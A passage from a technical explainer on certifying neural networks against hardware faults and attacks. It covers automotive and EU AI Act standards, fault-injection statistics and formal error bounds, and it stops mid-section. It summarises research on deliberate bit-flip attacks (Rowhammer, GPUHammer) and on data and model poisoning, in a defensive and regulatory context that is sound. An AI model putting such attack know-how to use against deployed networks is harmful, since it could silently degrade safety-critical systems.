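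A proof about bit flips could supply that argument, but it would have to cover more than one input. A flip that leaves the reading of one traffic light unchanged may alter the reading of the next, and ISO 26262 counts a fault as safe only if it does not significantly raise the probability of the hazard. Manufacturers normally support such claims with failure analysis and fault injection (deliberately causing faults in a test). The standard requires the calculation and the supporting analysis, but not a proof.

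For software, ISO 26262 relies on tracing and structural coverage, as DO-178C does, and neither method works for learned weights, for the same reasons as under DO-178C. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification at its levels C and D, but developers can reach either level without it.

### Performance limits and attacks

A camera network may miss a white lorry against a bright sky even when no bit is corrupted and the code is correct. ISO 21448 (2022) covers this hazard, which ISO 26262 excludes because nothing has failed. ISO 21448 deals with the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise when a system works as designed but is not good enough for the situation.

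Engineers using ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They reduce the known hazardous scenarios by redesigning the system or restricting its use, and search for unknown ones in simulations and on the road. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criterion and works out how much testing is needed to show that the system meets it. For example, if the limit is one dangerous false braking in 100,000 hours, about 300,000 hours of testing without one would be enough, with 95% confidence.

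The evidence therefore combines a test with a documented argument. Most certificates are local, so they help with scenarios already identified but don't help find unforeseen ones, which is the harder part of the work.

ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers attacks on vehicles and centers on a threat analysis and risk assessment. For a driver-assistance network, the things to protect would include the training data, the weights file and the camera signal. Engineers describe how someone could attack each and rate the possible harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy. They also rate how feasible the attack is, for instance from the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes. The two ratings give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the manufacturer decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

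In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, a carmaker needs an approved system for managing such risks before it can sell a new type of vehicle. The authority examines a documented process, supported by tests. A certificate would be used in the feasibility rating. If it showed that 50 planted examples could not change a decision, an attacker would need enough access to plant more than 50. But neither the standard nor the regulation specifies how many planted examples a network must withstand.

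### Standards written for learned components

Several newer documents try to fill the gap that neural networks leave in the older standards. They differ a good deal in legal weight and in the evidence they call for:

| Document | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800, road vehicles | specification, December 2024 | documented process and tests |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, functional safety and AI | technical report, January 2024 | none required |
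| ISO/IEC TS 22440, successor to TR 5469 | still a draft in 2025 | documented process and tests |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, robustness of neural networks | technical report, 2021 | none required |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2, formal methods for robustness | international standard, 2023 | proof |

ISO/PAS 8800 connects ISO 26262 with ISO 21448. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in the AI parts of a vehicle. The manufacturer derives safety requirements for the network from those for the whole vehicle, and specifies and checks the data sets. It then tests the network, monitors it on the road, and combines the results in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its use. The scope includes an accidental bit flip in a weight but not planted training data, which security engineers handle.

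TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can apply existing functional safety standards to the first. The second does not fit those standards completely, but known methods can still establish the necessary properties. For the third, no such methods are known. A collision-avoidance network that developers have checked against every entry of a finite table arguably comes close to the first class, while a large neural network that processes camera images belongs at best in the second.

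TR 5469 also distinguishes networks by how they are used. A network that makes safety decisions by itself needs more scrutiny than one that only helps engineers during development, and one that is fully separated from the safety function needs the least. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it cannot impose requirements. TS 22440 is meant to do that, in three parts that contain requirements, guidance and worked examples.

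ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the only document in the table about proofs. It explains how to choose and apply formal methods to four kinds of property: stability (whether the output stays the same across a range of inputs), sensitivity (how much the output varies), relevance (which inputs influenced the output), and reachability (which states a system can reach). The interval certificate for the small example network is a stability proof in this sense. The standard lets the user decide how large the range has to be. It deals with changes to inputs, so it has no ready-made procedure for uncertain weights or training data.

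Large networks often can't be proved robust, and industrial practice has to allow for that. In *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, Khedher, Awadid and colleagues recommend that manufacturers try formal evaluation first. If the network or its input is too large, manufacturers should attack the network with adversarial examples instead, and if an attack succeeds, they should improve the network, for example by training it on such examples. This is sensible advice for a developer, but an assessor should treat surviving the attacks as a test result, not a certificate. The procedure also covers only changes to the input.

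### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Standards of this kind are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its Article 15 sets requirements for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 15 also treats accidents and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which the provider may achieve with backups or other redundancy. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by outsiders to change how the system behaves. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, it lists data and model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws as weaknesses that technical measures should address where appropriate.

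The Act contains almost no numerical requirements. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum. The European Commission's *Article 15* summarises the requirement as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, with solutions suited to its risks and context. A provider therefore has to measure accuracy and document its protections against faults and attacks. It does not have to provide a mathematical proof, although a certificate would be strong evidence of resilience.

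These requirements do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for those in regulated products, but the standards that were supposed to explain them were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in electricity supply and road traffic management.
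- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts.

Existing products get a further exemption. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A scanner first sold in July 2028 could therefore remain on sale for years with a network that nobody has assessed under Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

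The 2026 regulation also stopped counting AI as a safety component if it serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. A system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for digital products, may count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration under that law covers the same requirements. Ordinary software security is therefore not enough by itself to meet the requirements on data poisoning.

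### Cars, railways, machinery and medical devices

Article 15 applies directly to products in Section A of Annex I. For products in Section B, which include cars, trains and aircraft, its requirements take effect only through each sector's own laws. When the EU writes new detailed rules for cars or trains, it has to take the requirements for high-risk AI into account, but it has no deadline for doing so.

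EN 50128, the European standard for railway software (2011), marks artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" at all four integrity levels, while IEC 61508 does so at three. A supplier may still use it but has to document the reasons. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023.

Machinery moved from Section A to Section B in 2026, but with a firmer obligation than cars or trains. The European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must reflect the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027 and already requires manufacturers to protect critical software and data against both accidental and intentional corruption, which covers stored weights whether a fault or an attack changes them. Safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning also need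 an assessment by an independent body, although it is debatable whether this includes a network that stops learning before delivery. The French occupational-safety organisation EUROGIP notes that no harmonised machinery standard covers AI yet. Until one does, manufacturers may rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

Medical devices remain in Section A. If a device needs an independent assessment under medical-device law and AI is one of its safety components, the assessor will have to check compliance with Article 15 as part of the same procedure. The Commission can still limit individual requirements where medical-device law gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance from January 2025 lists data poisoning as a threat to AI-enabled devices. It recommends that manufacturers describe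 their security controls and tests, so the US process, like the EU one, produces documents and test results.

### The draft standard on poisoning

If a provider follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared by then, on quality management. A separate European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, does not carry that presumption, but according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, it already sets baseline security requirements for AI and covers data poisoning.

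The standard intended for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a draft of May 2026 with a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. Germany's public comment period ran until 15 July 2026, as DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows. Providers who follow the draft identify what needs protection, where it is vulnerable, who might attack it and how serious the risk is. They then choose measures of five kinds. The draft applies all five to data poisoning and to model poisoning, where the target is the model itself or a ready-made component used in training. The examples here are illustrations and do not come from the draft:

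| Kind of measure | Against poisoned training data | Against a poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | restrict who can add examples | accept components only from checked suppliers |
| Detect | search for unusual or mislabelled examples | compare the weights with a trusted copy |
| Respond | stop training and isolate the data | take the model out of service |
| Resolve | remove the examples and retrain | restore or replace the model |
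| Control | limit what a wrong output can do | keep an independent backup function |

A certificate against poisoning fits best under control, which the draft defines as limiting, containing or managing the consequences of an attack. It shows that a certain number of bad examples cannot change a given decision, but it does not keep them out or find them.

CEN-CENELEC's draft defines model poisoning more broadly than the Act does. Article 15(5) refers to tampering with pre-trained components used in training, whereas the draft includes any intentional manipulation of a model's parameters. This covers an attacker who flips bits in the stored weights of a finished network. However, the draft leaves conventional computer security to other standards, so a provider could argue that protecting the memory chip falls under them. The draft does not cover accidental flips.

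Clause 11 covers verification, and its headings are all about testing rather than formal proof: poisoning-resistance testing, adversarial testing, confidentiality testing, tests for exploitable flaws in the model, and combined exercises in which a team plays the attacker. The difference matters a great deal for poisoning. In a typical test, developers plant some examples, retrain the network and see how it behaves. If an attacker could remove any three examples from a set of 1,000, testing every possible training set would mean training the network about 166 million times. If the attacker can also alter examples, exhaustive testing is infeasible. The certificates of Sosnin and colleagues cover every data set the attacker could produce within a stated limit, in a single computation.

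A further clause sets acceptance criteria for the tests, and according to the scope, the document provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. The acceptable risk depends on the intended purpose and the circumstances of use, so no single certified radius counts as a pass for every product.

According to its introduction, the draft "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks" and aims for resilience in proportion to the risk. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. A manufacturer whose network is too large to certify can therefore comply without a certificate.

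## What do hardware faults do to a running network, and how is the risk measured?

To show that a network's hardware meets a failure-rate limit, a manufacturer has to know how often faults occur and what share of them leads to a dangerous output. Chip makers can measure the fault rate, but the dangerous share depends on the network and, above all, on which bit changes.

### Kinds of fault

A soft error is a temporary bit flip. It often happens when a fast particle, such as a neutron from a cosmic-ray shower, deposits charge in a memory cell. Engineers call a flip caused this way a single-event upset. The particle does not damage the cell, which works normally again once the computer writes a new value to it.

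A stuck bit stays at 0 or 1 whatever the computer writes to it. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, list manufacturing defects, ageing and environmental stress among the causes. A stuck bit does no harm while the correct value matches it, so the fault may only show up when someone loads new weights.

Timing errors arise in the circuits that calculate. A processor works in steps set by a clock, and if heat or low voltage slows a signal, the next step starts from an old or half-finished value. The error may disappear when the chip cools, which makes it hard to reproduce.

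Processors sometimes return a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes more than three million simulator hours of faults in the logic gates of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large networks. Some of the wrong results were infinite, zero or not valid numbers. Others had certain bits flipped, usually more than one. Most experiments on neural networks flip only a single bit, so they model a particle hitting memory fairly well but are a poor guide to what happens when a processor miscalculates.

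The best-known way to flip bits deliberately is Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change.

### Weights, intermediate values and control logic

A flip in a stored weight lasts until someone reloads the weights, so it can affect every decision until then. A flip in an intermediate value affects only the current calculation. If h2 in the small example network drops from 1 to 0, the score for that input rises from 0.5 to 1.5, but the next input gets its correct score. Language models are an exception. They produce text word by word, and each word becomes part of the input for the next, so one wrong intermediate value can change the rest of an answer.

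Control logic determines which instruction runs next and which address the processor reads. A fault there may make a network skip a layer or fetch the wrong weights, and often the program crashes. A crash can be dangerous too, but the rest of the system can detect it.

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the outcomes of a fault into three groups. A masked fault leaves the output unchanged. ReLU, for example, masks any fault that turns one negative number into another, since both become zero. A detected unrecoverable error stops the program, and silent data corruption changes the output without a warning. Chai and colleagues count any change in a language model's output as corruption, even if the new wording gives the same answer, so corruption rates on this definition will be higher than the rate of harmful answers.

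### The A320 case

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air suddenly pitched nose-down. It lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to the US accident investigators' preliminary report, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). A notice from the French investigators, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, adds that the movement lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred as one flight-control computer took over from another. These computers run conventional software, not neural networks.

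Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. EASA ordered airlines to return affected aircraft to an earlier version of the computer before their next flight. According to a second Airbus statement (2025), around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and fewer than 100 were still waiting for the fix by 1 December. EASA warns in *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) that, in the worst case, the fault could move the elevator far enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits.

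The cause is still uncertain. Two physicists quoted in University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) found the word "intense" puzzling, because radiation that day was normal for the altitude. A large solar storm did not occur until 11 November. In its July 2026 directive, EASA still calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor". A soft error leaves no damage, so investigators may never be able to confirm one.

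In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), who helped write DO-178C, guesses that the new software version added a function that no second channel checked. If that is right, the update increased the share of bit flips that could move the elevator without making flips more frequent, and going back to the old version reduced that share. Engineers therefore have to measure the harmful share separately for each program or network, even when the hardware stays the same.

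### Why the position of the bit matters

Computers usually store fractional numbers in a floating-point format, which resembles scientific notation. A 32-bit number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two), and 23 for the fraction (the digits). Flipping a fraction bit changes the digits, while flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the number, possibly by an enormous factor.

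The example network contains the weight 0.5, which multiplies x1 in h2. For the input x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, some of the 32 possible flips in that weight have these effects:

| Flipped bit | New weight | New score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 | 0.49999994 |
| highest fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| sign bit | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| second-highest exponent bit | about 3 × 10^−20 | about 1 |
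| lowest exponent bit | 1 | 0 |
| highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 | about −1.7 × 10^38 |

Of all the possible flips, including those not shown in the table, only the table's last two cancel the decision to act. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the score by about 0.00000006, so bringing the score down to zero would take more than eight million changes of that size, all in the same direction. Flipping the highest exponent bit is enough on its own, and the result is so large that no other weight in the network can compensate for it.

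The highest exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, and nearly all weights are that small. Abumandour (2024), in *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, found this bit set to 1 in only 13 of the 221,794 parameters of a small image classifier. In all the others, flipping it would turn a small number into a huge one or an invalid value. In weights of 2 or more, the flip would shrink the number instead. The example network's weight of 3 would fall to almost nothing, and the score would become −1.

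Shorter formats can limit the damage, depending on how they use their bits. In the standard 16-bit format, which has five exponent bits, the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. Bfloat16, another 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits, so the weight still jumps to 1.7 × 10^38. Many networks on small devices store their weights as 8-bit integers, with a scale that converts them back into fractions. If the largest weight in the example's first layer is 1, flipping one bit of a weight in that layer changes it by at most about 1.

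*From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the error that bit flips cause in an integer. A flip in bit k, counting from zero, changes the integer by 2^k, which is a squared error of 4^k. If each bit of a B-bit integer flips independently with a small probability p, the expected squared error is roughly p × (4^B − 1)/3, where (4^B − 1)/3 is the sum of 4^k over all the bits. For eight bits this sum is 21,845. The top bit contributes 16,384 of it, or 75%, and the lowest four bits together contribute 0.4%.

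Bacellar and colleagues note that the formula may underestimate the damage when stuck cells, failed memory lines or bursts of flips hit many parts of a layer at once.

### What random faults do in experiments

Early experiments injected faults into image classifiers. Abumandour's thesis describes work by Hong and colleagues in which flipping the top exponent bit of a weight considerably reduced the network's accuracy for about 40% of the weights. The rest caused no such drop, since a huge weight does no harm if the value it multiplies is zero, or if it produces a large negative sum that ReLU then sets to zero. In the 2019 work on bit-flip attacks, 100 random flips had no significant effect, but that network used 8-bit weights.

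The contrast also appears inside a single network, because designers who convert the weights to 8-bit integers usually keep a few sensitive numbers, such as the constants added in each layer, at 32 bits. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) flipped one random bit at a time in a ResNet-18. The median loss of accuracy was zero for flips in the 8-bit weights and 75 percentage points for flips in the high-precision numbers. The 8-bit weights hold up to 99.8% of the parameter bits in the image networks they tested, so a random fault almost always lands where it does little harm.

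Large language models lose little accuracy on average when one random bit flips. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) tested three models with roughly 4 to 8.5 billion parameters on 13 tasks, using about 3,000 hours of GPU time. They flipped one random bit per run and ran every question ten times. Accuracy fell by at most 4.25 points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on tasks requiring longer answers. The models used the standard 16-bit format, in which one random flip in 16 hits the top exponent bit. Losses of this size would be consistent with most other flips being harmless.

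The damage depended on whether the flip hit an intermediate value or a weight. On a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 83.7% without faults. With a fault just as the model was producing the first word of its answer, accuracy fell to 79.5% if the flip hit an intermediate value and to 83.1% if it hit a weight. Weight faults did more damage in programming tasks, where the answers are long, because the weight stayed wrong for every word that followed. Flips while the model was reading the question reduced the share of correct programs from 42.4% to 40.2% if they hit an intermediate value and to 38.2% if they hit a weight.

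Faults in the last three or four blocks of layers did more harm than those in earlier blocks, because fewer calculations remained in which the error could fade. The most fragile step was one that compresses many values into fewer. When the flip hit that step in the last block of Microsoft's Phi model, accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell from 84.0% to 76.8%.

All of these losses were measured with a flip in every run. If only one run in a million has a flip, the average loss in service is about a millionth of the measured one. The average loss is also a poor measure of safety, because a fault that changes one answer in 20 may change a harmless answer or a vital one.

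Permanent faults can accumulate until a network fails completely. Dangarikar and Merkel trained a small digit classifier and fixed a growing share of its weights at zero to simulate such faults. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 70% with 40% of the weights stuck, and to 12%, close to guessing, with 80% stuck. The 70% is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 31 points. This spread means some networks were barely affected while others had nearly stopped working, so which weights fail seems to matter as much as how many.

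Their network had been through adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Similar networks without this training tolerated more stuck weights. Five runs of one small network are too few to be conclusive, but the result is a reason not to assume that robustness to one disturbance carries over to another.

### What deliberate flips have achieved

An attacker can choose which bit to flip. Rahaman and Bhunia (2026), in *LEAN*, estimate the damage from a flip by multiplying the size of the change in the weight by how sensitive the network's error is to that weight. In a ResNet-18, the most sensitive 1% of weights accounted for 19.5% of the total damage from flipped sign bits. The most sensitive weight was at least 10,000 times as sensitive as the median one.

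In Abumandour's thesis, flipping 14 of more than 58 million bits reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 85% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. In 2026, Abumandour and colleagues tested six image or speech networks and four language models against an attacker who did not know the values of the weights. When the attacker could freely choose which bits to flip, each model fell to the level of guessing in at least 81.5% of runs, and the median successful run needed no more than 24 flips. On a real server, where chosen bits are harder to flip, every model's median accuracy still fell to within 2.2 percentage points of guessing.

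For years, researchers demonstrated such attacks only on the memory of ordinary processors, although most large networks run on GPUs. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer flips on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. The attack produced only eight flips across the four memory banks tested, but one flip was enough to reduce the accuracy of five common image classifiers by 56% to 80% by hitting the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight.

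Lin and colleagues had switched off the card's error correction, which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair small errors. *GPUThor* (September 2026) counts four earlier attacks on graphics cards, each with only tens of bit flips per memory bank, and concludes that error correction had been sufficient against them. It then presents a stronger attack aimed at cards with error correction switched on. A manufacturer should therefore not rely on the low flip counts of 2025 as a lasting limit on what an attacker can do.

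### Measuring how often faults occur

Waiting for natural faults takes too long, so engineers put chips in a particle beam. *When solar radiation grounds our planes*, from the Australian nuclear science organisation ANSTO, describes ANSTO's accelerator centre as a place for such tests. Engineers count the errors and divide them by the number of particles that crossed each square centimetre. The result is the chip's cross-section, the area it effectively presents as a target. Multiplying the cross-section by the natural flow of particles gives the error rate in service.

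If a beam of 100 billion neutrons per square centimetre causes 50 errors in a chip, the chip's cross-section is 50 divided by 100 billion, or 5 × 10^−10 square centimetres. At sea level, about 13 neutrons of the relevant energies cross each square centimetre in an hour, so the chip would have 6.5 × 10^−9 errors an hour, or 6.5 FIT (failures in a billion hours). The short beam test delivers as many neutrons as the chip would receive in nearly eight billion hours at sea level.

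In a beam test, radiation hits the whole chip, including control logic that a simulation may leave out, but testers usually can't tell which bit caused a wrong output. An upset rate measured for sea level is also far too low for aircraft. University of Surrey's *World-first UK space weather probes capture biggest solar radiation spike* (2025) reports a peak of around 60 upsets per hour per gigabyte of memory during the November 2025 storm. Radiation at aircraft altitude was then almost ten times its normal level, which suggests about six upsets per hour per gigabyte on an ordinary flight. In extreme space weather, the figure could rise from a few per hour to thousands, according to University of Surrey's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation*.

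### Measuring how many faults do harm

Engineers measure the share of faults that are harmful by injecting simulated faults and counting the bad outputs. Chai and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail. The fastest method changes weights or intermediate values in the network's program, as Huang and colleagues did. A second method changes the data that individual GPU instructions use, which also captures crashes. The most detailed method simulates the chip's internal components, but it can be orders of magnitude slower and requires the chip's design, which manufacturers rarely publish for their newest chips.

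No one can try every fault at every moment, so engineers draw a random sample. The number of injections they need is

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected share of harmful faults, e is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If nothing is known about p, the cautious choice is 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of one percentage point, n is 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01², or about 9,600. The size of the memory hardly matters. A memory of one million bits needs about 9,500 injections and a far larger one about 9,600.

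Published experiments are often smaller. To study abnormal behaviour, Chai and colleagues did 4,000 runs per model, which gives a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. They did only 500 runs for each bit position, which gives a margin of 4.4 points. With 500 runs, they could distinguish a harmless bit from a disastrous one, but not rank bits with similar effects.

A margin of error of one percentage point is also too coarse if only around 1% of faults are harmful. Measuring that share to within a tenth of a point takes about 38,000 fault injections.

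If no injected fault does harm, the true share of harmful faults may still be above zero, but the test sets an upper limit on it. If the true share is p, the chance of n harmless results in a row is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so with 95% confidence the share is no higher than that. After 9,600 harmless injections, the limit is about 0.03%. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one fault in a million is harmful, an engineer would need about three million injections, all harmless.

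### From upsets to a failure rate

The failure rate is the rate of upsets multiplied by the share that are harmful. If a memory has 100 FIT of raw upsets and 1% of them are harmful, the failure rate is 1 FIT. Any uncertainty in the harmful share carries over to the failure rate. If the 1% came from a sample of 9,600 injections, the 95% range is about 0.8 to 1.2 FIT. If none of the 9,600 had been harmful, the upper limit would be 0.03 FIT.

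Both factors have to describe the real conditions of use. A ResNet-18 with 8-bit weights occupies about 11 megabytes. In ordinary flight, at six upsets per hour per gigabyte, it would have roughly one upset every 15 hours if nothing corrected them, or about 67 million FIT. To stay below one failure in 100,000 hours, aviation's limit for a major failure, no more than 0.015% of the upsets could be harmful. Showing this would take about 20,000 injections with no harmful result.

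Each of those injections would also have to be tested on many images, because a flipped weight may stay in memory for the rest of the flight, and a fault that has no effect over open sea could be harmful on the approach to a runway. A test that left out the images on which faults do harm would underestimate the share of harmful faults, however many bits it sampled.

The calculation does not apply to an attacker, because it averages over randomly chosen positions. That ResNet-18 has about 90 million bits. If 9,600 random injections do no harm, up to 0.03% of the bits, or about 28,000, could still be harmful. This is reassuring for random faults, but an attacker needs only one of those bits. If the network had just one disastrous bit, the test would have about a 1 in 9,300 chance of finding it.

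An engineer could in principle test all 90 million bits one by one. But an attacker who can flip two bits has about four quadrillion pairs to choose from, which is too many to test, so a guarantee against such an attacker requires a proof.

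## How far can corrupted weights or neurons move the output?

Proving how far a fault can move the output means tracking the error from where it enters the network to the output. Each layer multiplies the error by its weights and sums the results at each neuron, and an activation function such as ReLU may then shrink or remove it. If the error is bounded at every step, the change in the output is bounded too. The example network's score is 0.5 for the input x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, so any fault that provably lowers the score by less than 0.5 leaves the decision at "act".

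### Neurons that stop or send wrong values

The simplest fault to analyse is a neuron that stops working, so the next layer receives zero from it. If h1 fails, the example network's score is 0 − 1 = −1 and the decision reverses, but if h2 fails, the score rises to 1.5 and the decision does not change.

Checking every case works for two neurons but not for many. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, imagine a satellite chip with 150 neurons, 50 of which may fail over ten years. An engineer would have to test each of the roughly 2 × 10^40 possible sets of 50 failed neurons on every possible input.

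*When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) replaces testing with a formula. It distinguishes neurons that crash, which send nothing, from "Byzantine" neurons, which may send any value. In both cases, the network can absorb faults only if it is more accurate than it needs to be. If its output is always within ε′ of the ideal function and the application tolerates an error of ε, faults can change the output by up to ε − ε′ without exceeding that tolerance.

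In a network with one layer of neurons that send values between 0 and 1, losing a neuron changes the output by at most w, the largest absolute weight leading to the output. The network therefore tolerates the crash of any (ε − ε′)/w neurons. If the spare accuracy, ε − ε′, is 0.5 and w is 0.1, it tolerates five crashes. No better general limit exists, because the crashed neurons could be those with the largest weights, all sending values close to 1.

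For L layers, the output error is at most

C × Σ f_l × w_(L+1) × Π [K × (N_k − f_k) × w_k]

The sum runs over all layers l, and the product over the layers k between l and the output. N_k is the number of neurons in layer k, and f_k is the number that have failed. w_k is the largest weight entering layer k, and K is the steepest slope of the activation function. C is the largest difference between what a failed neuron sends and what it should send. For crashes, C is 1 if values lie between 0 and 1.

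Each layer that an error passes through multiplies the limit on the output change by the product of the activation function's steepest slope, the layer's width and the largest weight. For example, a network might have two layers of 100 neurons, no weight above 0.1, and a sigmoid activation function, an S-shaped curve with a steepest slope of 1/4. One crashed neuron in the second layer changes the output by at most 0.1. One in the first layer affects all 100 neurons of the second, so it can change the output by up to 1/4 × 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.25. Every further layer of this kind multiplies the limit by 2.5, or by 10 with ReLU, whose slope is 1. The limit shrinks from layer to layer only if the product is below 1.

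If C has no limit, a single Byzantine neuron in the last layer can move the output by any amount, so no network tolerates even one. Digital hardware comes close to this case, since one flipped exponent bit can turn 0.5 into 1.7 × 10^38. The formula therefore gives a useful answer only if the designer restricts the values that neurons can send. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui define C as the largest value sent, but the bound should use the largest deviation from the correct value, which can reach C + 1 if a neuron that should send 1 sends −C instead.

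The formula also covers failed connections. A weight stuck at zero, for example, is a crashed connection that removes one contribution from one neuron's sum, which changes that neuron's output by at most K times that contribution.

The limit can be far too cautious for a particular network. The example network's largest output weight is 3 and its largest hidden value for this input is 1, so the formula allows for a change of 3 after one crash. Losing one neuron actually changes the output by only 1.5 or 1, depending on the neuron, because the weight of 3 belongs to the neuron with the smaller value. The formula also leaves out the direction of the change, so it cannot certify that losing h2 is harmless.

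El Mhamdi and colleagues used average weights instead of the largest ones to get closer to typical behaviour. They compared the result with every possible set of crashes in small random networks, and with a limited number of crashes in digit classifiers. This estimate of the expected damage takes little computation, but it doesn't cover the worst set of crashes.

Spare accuracy is also hard to infer from a network's size. Dangarikar and Merkel removed the smallest 40% of the weights from their digit classifiers, retrained the classifiers, and then fixed 40% of the remaining weights at zero. The pruned networks averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 70% for the unpruned networks. Results varied too much between the five runs to conclude that pruning helps, but it clearly did not make the networks more fragile, as would be expected if spare weights were their main protection.

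### Weights that may each change by up to e

Small errors in many weights call for a different calculation. Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, consider classifiers, which compute a score for each class and choose the highest. Let f_c be the score of the correct class and f_j the score of any other class j. For a fixed input, the problem is to find the smallest value of

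f_c(V) − max f_j(V)

over all sets of weights V in which each weight differs from its trained value by at most e. If that value is positive, no permitted change reverses the decision. The certified radius is the largest e for which the method can show this.

The example network has a single score, so the problem is to find its smallest value. Suppose first that only the two output weights, 3 and −1, can change, each by up to e. The hidden values stay at 0.5 and 1, so the smallest score is (3 − e) × 0.5 − (1 + e) × 1 = 0.5 − 1.5e. This is positive, and the decision is safe, when e is below 1/3.

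Now let all six weights vary:

- The input to h1 has centre 0.5 and half-width e × (1 + 0.5) = 1.5e.
- The input to h2 has centre 1 and the same half-width.
- The lowest score is (3 − e)(0.5 − 1.5e) − (1 + e)(1 + 1.5e) = 0.5 − 7.5e.

The decision is therefore safe for e below 1/15. Interval bound propagation gave the same figure for uncertain inputs, but the true limit there was 1/13. For uncertain weights, 1/15 is exact because each weight appears only once in the calculation, so all six can take their worst values together. At e = 1/15, these values give h1 = 0.4, h2 = 1.1 and a score of zero. In a deeper network, several neurons would depend on the same uncertain h1, and the intervals would again be too wide.

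Weng and colleagues reduce this looseness with linear formulas. When only one layer's weights are uncertain, the method works as follows:

1. The values entering that layer are known exactly, because nothing before it has changed. Each neuron's input can move by at most e times the sum of those values, ignoring signs.
2. If the resulting range lies on one side of zero, ReLU is linear there. Otherwise, two parallel lines enclose it. For an input y between −1 and 3, for example, ReLU's output lies between 0.75y and 0.75(y + 1).
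3. The method carries these lines through the later layers, choosing the upper or lower one according to the sign of each weight. Every class score then has an upper and a lower limit that are linear in the uncertain weights.
4. A linear formula's extreme values within ±e have a simple closed form. The method compares the lowest score of the correct class with the highest scores of the others, and searches for the largest e that keeps the difference positive.

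This relaxation is sound because the true scores always lie between the limits. It may miss part of the safe range because the lines also enclose values that ReLU never produces.

Weng and colleagues tested fully connected networks with ten layers and compared the certified radii with the weight changes made by an actual attack. The figures below are for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), with one layer changed at a time:

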